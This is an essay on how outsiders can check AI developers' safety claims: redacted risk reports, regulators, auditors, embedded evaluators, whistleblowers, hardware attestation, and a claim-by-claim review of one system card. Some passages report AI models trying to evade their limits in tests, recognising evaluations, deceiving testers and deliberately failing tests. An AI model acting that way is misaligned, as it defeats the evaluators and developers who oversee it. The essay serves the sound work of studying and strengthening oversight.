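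Two of the missing subjects mattered to METR's assessment. One was how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4. The other was how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4, which affected whether the report's conclusions applied to the newer model. METR asked Anthropic to summarise this material for the public.

The final report disclosed that Anthropic had given METR some details about Opus 4.1 and an estimate of the increase in "effective compute" behind Opus 4. Effective compute is the computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without improving its algorithms. The estimate remained secret, and METR agreed that it should. But METR relied on redacted information when it agreed that the conclusions covered Opus 4.1, so anyone who relies on the report for that model is relying on METR's judgement.

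A post on the forum LessWrong, *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, praised this arrangement as a way to publish risk reports without leaking sensitive information. It is better than asking the public to trust the developer alone, but Anthropic supplied most of the private evidence. In the pilot, it also set the four criteria for judging the redactions: their scope, the stated reasons, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements. METR could judge whether a passage deserved to be secret, but was less able to judge whether it was true or whether Anthropic had other relevant records it did not hand over.

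Most redacted model cards will have no such review. Suppose a card reads, "The model completed the cyberattack task in [redacted: trade secret] of ten attempts, which is below our threshold." The redacted number is a test result, and it is hard to see how a rival could use it to build a better model. The claim that the model is below the threshold depends entirely on that number, and no outsider has reported seeing it. A reader should treat the claim as the developer's unsupported opinion and ask for at least a range, such as "fewer than three". If the developer refuses, it could still publish a hash of the unredacted card so that it can later prove it has not changed the number.

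## Checks by people with private access

People with private access can confirm things that a reader of the model card can't, including, in some cases, numbers the developer has redacted. Regulators and courts can order a company to hand over evidence. Auditors and evaluators see what their agreements with the company allow. Employees see what their jobs require, and the law protects some of them if they report a danger. The public may hear only part of what these people find.

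### What regulators can demand

The European Commission has the broadest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from a developer, and Article 92 lets it test the model if the documents don't show whether the company is complying, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do the testing and can ask for the source code. A company that supplies misleading information or refuses access faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

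If a model card redacted the number of successes in ten attempts at a hacking task, the Commission could demand the number, ask for the logs of those attempts, and run the task again with a larger budget. But the Act's confidentiality rules would cover what the Commission found, so the public might not learn of it unless the Commission took formal action.

American state officials have less information, since developers need not send them unredacted model cards. According to The Paypers, New York's research centre at Binghamton University has $55 million in donations and capital, and will help the state test models and review companies' safety frameworks. Unless companies cooperate, though, the centre may have access only to the released models and published frameworks that everyone else can examine.

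Both states rely heavily on penalties for false statements. California's limit is $1 million per violation, while New York's is $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. Three violations could cost a company up to $3 million in California and $7 million in New York. According to National Law Review, New York's penalties cover certain misleading statements, failures to report incidents, and failures to follow the company's own framework. Large developers have annual revenue above $500 million, so $7 million would be less than 1.4 per cent of a year's revenue.

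Only the state can bring these cases, because neither law lets private parties sue over a violation. New York's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, so that office should at least have staff assigned to look for false statements.

In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues argue for combining public disclosure with government checks. They argue that AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in policies that don't work, while delay leaves people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure checked by government bodies produces evidence for better rules later. The title phrase comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whose aim was to reduce serious risks without blocking innovation.

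This is a good argument for disclosure, but it depends on verification, and SB 53 provides little of that because no office has to check transparency reports. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Some of the report's contributors now have a stake in the outcome. One of its writers has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, another works at Transluce, a non-profit evaluating OpenAI's models, and a member of its advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

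Governor Gavin Newsom proposed going much further on 18 November. Under the recommendations in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Gillian Hadfield, who proposed a national registry of models in 2023, was among the experts advising on the plan. The legislature would have to turn the recommendations into law.

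An easier improvement is for states to share the confidential reports they already receive. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending them through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. New York is a natural place to start because its AI office is part of the Department of Financial Services. Large developers will file their summaries of internal-use risk with that office, normally within 30 days of the end of each quarter. New York could then share the summaries with officials in other states, including states without a frontier AI law.

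Narayan is mainly concerned about models that companies run only internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products. More officials would learn about those models from a shared report, and California and New York could compare what a company told each of them about the same quarter and ask about any differences. But the comparison would not reveal a mistake that the company made in both filings. Each state that receives a report would also need to make sure its own public-records law protects the report from disclosure.

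### Auditors for hire

Illinois will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, which The Paypers describes as an audit of compliance. An auditor who reads internal records can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, that the right people approved a release, and that the published summary matches the full assessment. The auditor can't conclude that the model is safe, because a company whose framework calls for a weak test can pass the audit by running that test as promised.

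California has begun to regulate AI auditors through two bills that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state register of auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 sets up a system for approving independent verification organisations, which will assess models for safety and risk. The state is due to certify these organisations by 2028, according to Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*. A listing in the register will show that an auditor is subject to the state's standards, but not whether a particular audit was thorough.

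Money is a harder problem than registration. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the state assemblymember who wrote AB 1405, said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". An evaluator with that worry might soften its wording or omit a finding, and readers of the audit would have no way to tell.

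Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares this with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop around for the rating they wanted. She suggests that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. A pool would stop a company from cutting off an evaluator's income, but the company could still refuse to let the evaluator back in unless a law guaranteed access.

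An evaluator who takes no fee may still need the company's money. METR used $400,000 worth of tokens to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Stan reports that OpenAI paid for them in credits. Few non-profits could easily afford that for a single incident.

Legal requirements may not produce better audits. Bauer-Kahan thinks that strong requirements can prevent companies from commissioning tests just to reassure the public. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law. Both could be right, since a legal duty can improve audits at careless companies while leading others to do less than they would have done voluntarily. Illinois should provide the first real evidence.

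### What became of the September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this and said evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

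Trump's AI accord calls for four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the auditors' reports. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and doesn't name the auditors or set detailed standards for what they must test.

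Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in keeping its promise on access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Days earlier, Reuters reported that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic had recently become more open in the negotiations. Six METR employees now have company hardware and office space.

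OpenAI named METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms of access differ a good deal between evaluators, even those working with the same company.

| Evaluator | What it may examine | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Its findings, which Anthropic can't veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly question them |
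| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, over four months | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and a large number of past transcripts, over six weeks | A report on released models only; OpenAI may request redactions |

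Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, takes the same view of the whole programme. He welcomes the work and the choice of partners, but argues that OpenAI has retreated from Altman's pledge to the weaker commitments in the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked its assessments to the accord in its announcement.

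Access to staff is one of the main disputes. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

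Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This helps keep rumours out of the report, but it also lets OpenAI keep out a true statement by declining to confirm it, if there is no other evidence. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights to explain the limits of Apollo's work an essential part of the agreement. It helps to read these explanations before the findings.

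The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may matter more. Transluce will study at least one such model, and the prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was also internal. If Transluce finds that an internal model deceives its testers, it can tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but it can't publish the finding. This fits the accord's plan for board oversight but is little help to readers of the published version. Transluce was due to start in early December, so its report is unlikely to appear before 2027.

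METR has more freedom in its assessment at OpenAI. It will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI chose the run, but METR will set its own priorities within it. Goodfire's assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it less like an audit, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work.

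Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator. It will pay Accenture for the work, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate. Accenture may still do careful work, but a favourable report from it would be weaker evidence than the same report from a group that had no other business with Anthropic.

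### Employees who report wrongdoing

Employees may know things that no evaluator thought to ask about, such as a test the company abandoned after bad early results or a warning a manager ignored. SB 53 protects some of these employees. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that a developer may not retaliate against covered employees who disclose information about catastrophic risks, and that employees can sue if it does. This right to sue is an exception to the law's general ban on private lawsuits.

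SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department may have to rely on other laws. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or created a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, and certain people inside the company, but not reports to embedded evaluators or journalists. A worker at OpenAI who wanted to warn Apollo about a missing test would therefore have to consider both these limits and Apollo's duty to involve the company.

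Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. One person's account can be wrong or incomplete, since most employees see only a small part of a company's work. Such an account is often most useful for helping an investigator decide which documents to request.

### Courts and subpoenas

Courts can compel a company to hand over those documents. In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant records from the other and question its witnesses under oath. Either side can also use a subpoena, a legal order to produce evidence or testify, to get material from outsiders such as a testing firm. Government investigators have similar powers before a case begins. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI companies.

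These powers suit specific questions. In the hospital's lawsuit imagined earlier, its lawyers could demand the test records and the emails about how to word the model card. They could then ask the person who wrote the disputed sentence whether the outside firm had said that. Because lying under oath is a crime, the answer would carry more weight than a reply from the company's press office.

But a court can consider only the dispute in front of it, and the evidence may arrive years after the model is out of use. Judges often issue protective orders that keep trade secrets out of public view, and many cases settle before the public sees the main evidence.

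### Five questions to ask about an audit

Terms such as "independent audit" and "external evaluation" can describe anything from a week with the public product to months inside the company. These five questions help tell them apart:

1. Who paid for the work, including the computing power, and does the evaluator do other business with the company?
2. Who chose the scope, and could the evaluator change it after finding something unexpected?
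3. What did the evaluator see, and what did it ask for without getting?
4. Who controlled publication, and did any redaction affect the conclusions?
5. What level of assurance does the evaluator claim?

Transluce has answered most of these questions before starting. OpenAI pays it no fee but covers the computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. The two have agreed on a scope, and OpenAI decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions. A reader could reasonably rely on its report to judge the quality of the tests it examined, but not OpenAI's safety in general.

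For the fifth question, a published scale of AI Assurance Levels runs from AAL-1 to AAL-4. AAL-1 covers audits of a system over a limited period, while AAL-4 calls for continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. A six-week pilot in which the company picks the tests and transcripts belongs near the bottom. Its findings may still be right, but the evaluator has to trust the company not to have held back the worst material.

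The imagined model card's sentence about an outside firm answers none of the five questions. A reader who can make only one request of the developer should probably ask for the firm's own report, because a good report would answer most of the questions.

### Test results signed by a chip

A developer could prove some facts about a test without letting anyone see the model. The method uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip holds a secret signing key and can use it to produce an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which software is running in the protected area. An evaluation could work like this:

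1. The evaluator writes a testing program, including the harness and the scoring rule, and publishes its hash.
2. The chip loads the program into the protected area and signs a hash of it. The developer and the evaluator both check that it matches the program they agreed on.
3. The developer sends in the model's weights and the evaluator sends in the test questions, both encrypted. Only the program can decrypt them, so neither side sees the other's secrets.
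4. The program hashes the weights and the questions, runs the test and scores the answers.
5. It writes the hashes, the settings and the score into a short record, together with a random number that the evaluator has just supplied, and signs the record with a key that the attestation vouches for.
6. A reader checks the signatures against the chip maker's certificate and compares the hash of the weights with the one in the model card.

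If the developer changes the record from three successes in ten attempts to two, the signature no longer matches. If it tested a weaker checkpoint than the one described in the card, the hashes of the weights differ. The random number stops it from presenting an old record as new. For a closed model, this would be much stronger evidence than outsiders can get by comparing answers. To show that customers get the same model, the developer would also have to run its public service on attested hardware and let customers check the hash.

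The signature can't show that the test was good. A faulty test, or a model that fails on purpose, will still produce a score with a valid signature. A developer could also run the program 20 times and publish only the most favorable record, unless every run went into an append-only log.

Published trials suggest that the computing overhead is modest. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues found that the slowdown on Nvidia's Hopper chips was below 7 per cent for most typical queries, and close to zero for larger models and longer texts. Most of the delay came from moving data to and from the chip, so the overhead could be higher for a frontier model, which runs across many chips at once. Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype of such an audit in 2025 and ran standard tests on Llama 3.1, which is far smaller than today's frontier models.

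Security is a bigger worry than speed. In October 2025, academics published an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 worth of equipment to extract signing keys from recent server chips. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, and a developer has that access if the test runs in its own data centre. With the key, the developer could sign any result. A neutral site would be safer, but the developer would have to trust that site with its encrypted weights.

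Zero-knowledge proofs can show mathematically that a computation was done correctly, without revealing its secret inputs or requiring trust in a chip. A developer could use one to prove that a particular set of weights produced a particular answer while keeping the weights private. These proofs are still slow to produce. zkLLM, a system published by Sun, Li and Zhang in 2024, took just under 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a test of 1,000 questions with one pass each would take about ten days, and a hacking test in which the model writes millions of tokens would be impractical.

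## One system card checked claim by claim

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 contains claims of very different kinds, from a coding score that any customer could try to reproduce to a judgement about the risk of catastrophe. Five of them are:

- The model scored 66.4 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test.
- It has the abilities that matter for making known chemical and biological weapons, but not novel ones.
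- AI has not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of Anthropic's own development work.
- The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developer did not intend, is low.
- Outside organisations tested the model before release, and their findings were consistent with Anthropic's.

Anthropic dated the card 22 September 2026, the day it released the model, and keeps it on its own server. The title page has no version number. Anthropic added a changelog to the front of the Opus 4.8 card six days after that model's release. A copy of the new card from 29 September has no changelog there, so Anthropic had logged no corrections in the first week. It may have logged some since, so it would be worth checking a fresh copy before using the card.

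### The coding score

Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests whether a model can complete long professional tasks by typing commands into a computer. Exame's *Anthropic lança Claude Opus 5.5, com desempenho do Fable 5.1* (2026), a Brazilian news report from the day of release, gives Anthropic's scores as 66.4 per cent for Opus 5.5, 57.9 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 52.3 per cent for the older Opus 5.

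This is the easiest of the five claims to check, because anyone can buy access to the model. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) gives the price as $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. A tester would need to match Anthropic's harness, number of attempts and effort setting. The effort setting matters because Opus 5.5 always reasons before it answers, and the user chooses how much.

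Two safeguards could still distort the comparison. Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to Opus 4.8, so if the test includes any, an outsider may be partly measuring an older model. Accounts opened since 31 August can't edit the model's earlier context, which could interfere with a harness that shortens long conversations by rewriting them.

No one outside Anthropic seems to have published a run of this test on Opus 5.5 by early December. News reports don't independently confirm the score, since they repeat Anthropic's number and sometimes misstate it. Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model* described the lead over Astra as "8.5% higher efficiency", but the gap is 8.5 percentage points and the test doesn't measure efficiency. According to the same article, Astra did better on a related science test.

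Even an exact reproduction of the score would support only a narrow conclusion. Six days later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reported a Terminal-Bench score of 70.6 per cent for a smaller, cheaper model, whose predecessor had scored 10.3 per cent. Anthropic still recommends Opus for complex work that needs careful judgement, and Sonnet for well-defined everyday tasks. A customer who relied on Terminal-Bench alone would choose Sonnet for the complex work. According to Exame, Anthropic had warned when it launched Opus 5.5 that differences on such tests had become a less reliable guide to differences in real use.

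### Chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous abilities, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 for weapons that already exist and CB-2 for novel ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and has given it the same biological safeguards as its Fable models.

A reader can accept the first half fairly easily, because it commits Anthropic to restricting its own product. The second half deserves more scrutiny. Anthropic supports it mainly by comparing Opus 5.5 with Claude Mythos 5.1, whose card came out three weeks earlier. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos across the tests and still had several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying for CB-2. The reader therefore has to check the Mythos card as well, and any mistake in judging Mythos would carry over to Opus.

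Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the successor's card on an exercise in which teams used Claude on research scenarios, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 8.4 working days for work done with Opus 5.5 and 15 for work done with Mythos 5.2. Opus 5.5 evidently saved its users a good deal of time, but the graders did not think any team had produced a workable plan. No team's report to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

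Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, and the same reasoning would apply to the weaker Opus 5.5. But he asks what number would have crossed the threshold. Without an answer, a reader can't tell whether 8.4 days is far below the threshold or just under it. He also bases his opinion on Anthropic's published results rather than on a second test.

The definition of CB-2 has changed too. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold used to describe a model that could assist "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". In version 3.3 of the policy, it describes a model that could stand in for world-leading specialists through the whole development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that saved a competent team two weeks might meet the old wording and not the new one. Anthropic's stated reason for its finding on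 Opus 5.5 is that the model's failures limit its ability to "substitute for scarce human expertise", which fits the newer wording.

Outsiders can't repeat these tests with an ordinary account, because the safeguards would interfere. Organisations doing legitimate biological research can apply to Anthropic for wider access, which might let some of them repeat parts of the work. SecureBio's review won't check these results, because it covers Anthropic's August risk report, which came before Opus 5.5.

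### The pace of AI development

If AI speeds up the work of building better AI, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic states in the card that its internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in its development work. That statement could be true even if there were a large speed-up, provided it was too recent to count as sustained, owed too much to something other than AI, or fell a little short of double.

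METR was already working inside Anthropic when the card came out. It was there from 12 August to 29 October, with access to computing data, interviews with staff and the results of unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index, which combines many benchmarks, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

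These figures don't necessarily contradict the card. If r is the new pace as a multiple of the old one, and AI accounts for a share s of the increase, the pace attributable to AI is:

1 + s(r − 1) = 1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

That is below the threshold of 2, but the two ends of the interval give 1.4 and 2.4, so the threshold is well within the range. The calculation is rough because the 80 per cent is for October, while the 1.9 is an average over the previous year, and METR thought AI's contribution had been growing.

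Other findings by METR are harder to reconcile with the card. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's researchers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for this danger, two months before the card appeared. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying it looked to her as if Anthropic had already crossed the threshold of "dramatic acceleration", according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

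METR's estimate may also be too high. The index measures tasks that are easy to mark, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. But The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic employees using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave these ratings little weight because the polls were casual and one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

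An outsider can't redo the calculation properly. Anthropic's card for its smaller Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. Anyone working from public scores would miss those models and probably underestimate the acceleration.

Most of the evidence METR found most informative is also missing from its own report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted this evidence because it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

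Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing exactly what drove the speed-up would give rivals a roadmap and increase the risk that worried METR. This is a better reason than most for withholding results, because the findings here are hard to separate from the methods. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood against its policy. Readers of the September card should look for that analysis before relying on the claim.

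### The "low" risk of misalignment

The card refers readers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, for this rating. Opus 5.5 came out the following month, so the rating depends on an argument about earlier models and on Anthropic's judgement that the argument still holds for the new one.

The argument in the August report has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely to run through all of a model's behaviour. Anthropic explains its reasoning in enough detail for readers to challenge it. But much of the support comes from how the company trains its models and monitors their use by staff, which outsiders can't reproduce. The report also includes Claude's own review of the assessment, which doesn't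 really count as an outside opinion.

In August, Anthropic warned, among other limitations, that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed. When it released Opus 5.5 in September, it acknowledged signs that the model frequently suspects it is being evaluated, and that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The August warning therefore applies directly to Opus 5.5.

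This weakens the most impressive test result, which is that Opus 5.5 tried to get around its limits in simulated scenarios about 85 per cent less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. Anthropic called every attempt low in severity. Readers also can't tell from a percentage reduction how common the behaviour was, because a fall of 85 per cent could be from 20 attempts to three or from 2,000 to 300.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as the strongest performer to date on this audit of behaviour. But the card's summary also reports that when Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the safeguards used in the released product, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model in the comparison. This disclosure shows that Anthropic didn't hide every bad result, but it doesn't prove that nothing else is missing.

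Readers can also compare the rating with the previous one. In the July card for Opus 5, Anthropic described its Fable 5 model as posing "very low" alignment risk and said that Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties. By September the rating was "low". The September card describes the assessment as unchanged since August, so anyone who read only that card would not notice the difference from July. The two cards word the risk slightly differently, and the ratings may not be on exactly the same scale.

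METR has read a private version of the August report, but its published review covers the chapter on automated research, not the one on misalignment. Mowshowitz tentatively accepts the "low" rating for the newer Mythos 5.2, again based on what Anthropic published.

### What the outside testers did

The fifth claim is easier to check because one of the testers published its own account. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model and used five tasks. One was a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR did the work unpaid. It drafted the summary that appears in the card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

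METR set out to assess whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. Anthropic describes the findings as "consistent with" its own determination, which is fair but easy to read too much into. METR said its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". It also did not try to assess alignment, so its findings are not evidence for the "low" rating.

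Anthropic named a second tester, Frontier Design, which doesn't seem to have published its own account, so readers depend on Anthropic to learn what Frontier Design did and found.

### The five claims in a table

Most cells in the table give one of three answers: confirmed, partly confirmed, or not open to public checking. The Terminal-Bench score belongs in a fourth category because outsiders could check it but apparently have not.

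| Claim | Authentic? | About the model in use? | Accurate? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Confirmed | Not open to public checking | Open to checking, but unconfirmed | Not open to public checking |
| CB-1 but not CB-2 | Partly confirmed | Not open to public checking | Not open to public checking | Not open to public checking |
| No sustained twofold speed-up | Partly confirmed | Partly confirmed | Partly confirmed, and disputed | Not open to public checking |
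| "Low" misalignment risk | Partly confirmed | Not open to public checking | Not open to public checking | Not open to public checking |
| External testing | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Partly confirmed | Partly confirmed |

Exame and METR each recorded one of the claims on the day of release, so two rows are marked "confirmed" under authenticity. For the other three claims, the evidence is Anthropic's own file and the copy from 29 September, and neither rules out an unannounced change during the first week. An archived copy from 22 September would show whether there was one.

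The speed-up claim is about a company, not a single model, so the second column records whether METR examined the same thing. It did in part, but its data ran into October and included newer models. On completeness, the external testing row gets a better answer than the others because METR described the terms it worked under. Nobody outside Anthropic can say how many other tests the company ran and left out.

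### How OpenAI's cards would compare

Several of these answers would be different for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI revised the model's published scores after launch, so a reader would have to specify which version of a score they were checking. But the ARC Prize Foundation's runs confirm at least one of Astra's benchmark scores, while the Terminal-Bench score has no outside confirmation.

METR's involvement differs as well. As of 20 November, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* listed its evaluations of Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of Astra. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. Anthropic had less control over the Opus 5.5 summary, which it could edit but which METR signed off. But OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a version called "railfree" and the model's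 raw reasoning. A tester with the final checkpoint can say much more about whether the record describes the model in use.

OpenAI's cards also tend to be shorter. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz called the GPT-5.5 card "stingy" beside Anthropic's, which he compared to doorstops. But OpenAI's contents list shows sections on tests of the model's cyberattack safeguards by the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers, so a reader interested in those safeguards might learn more from the shorter card.

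The largest difference is probably in the speed-up claim. METR's November study covers only Anthropic. OpenAI has said it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, but METR's current work at OpenAI concerns misbehaviour during training, not the pace of development. If OpenAI wrote in a card that AI had not doubled its pace of development, readers would have no comparable outside estimate to check it against.
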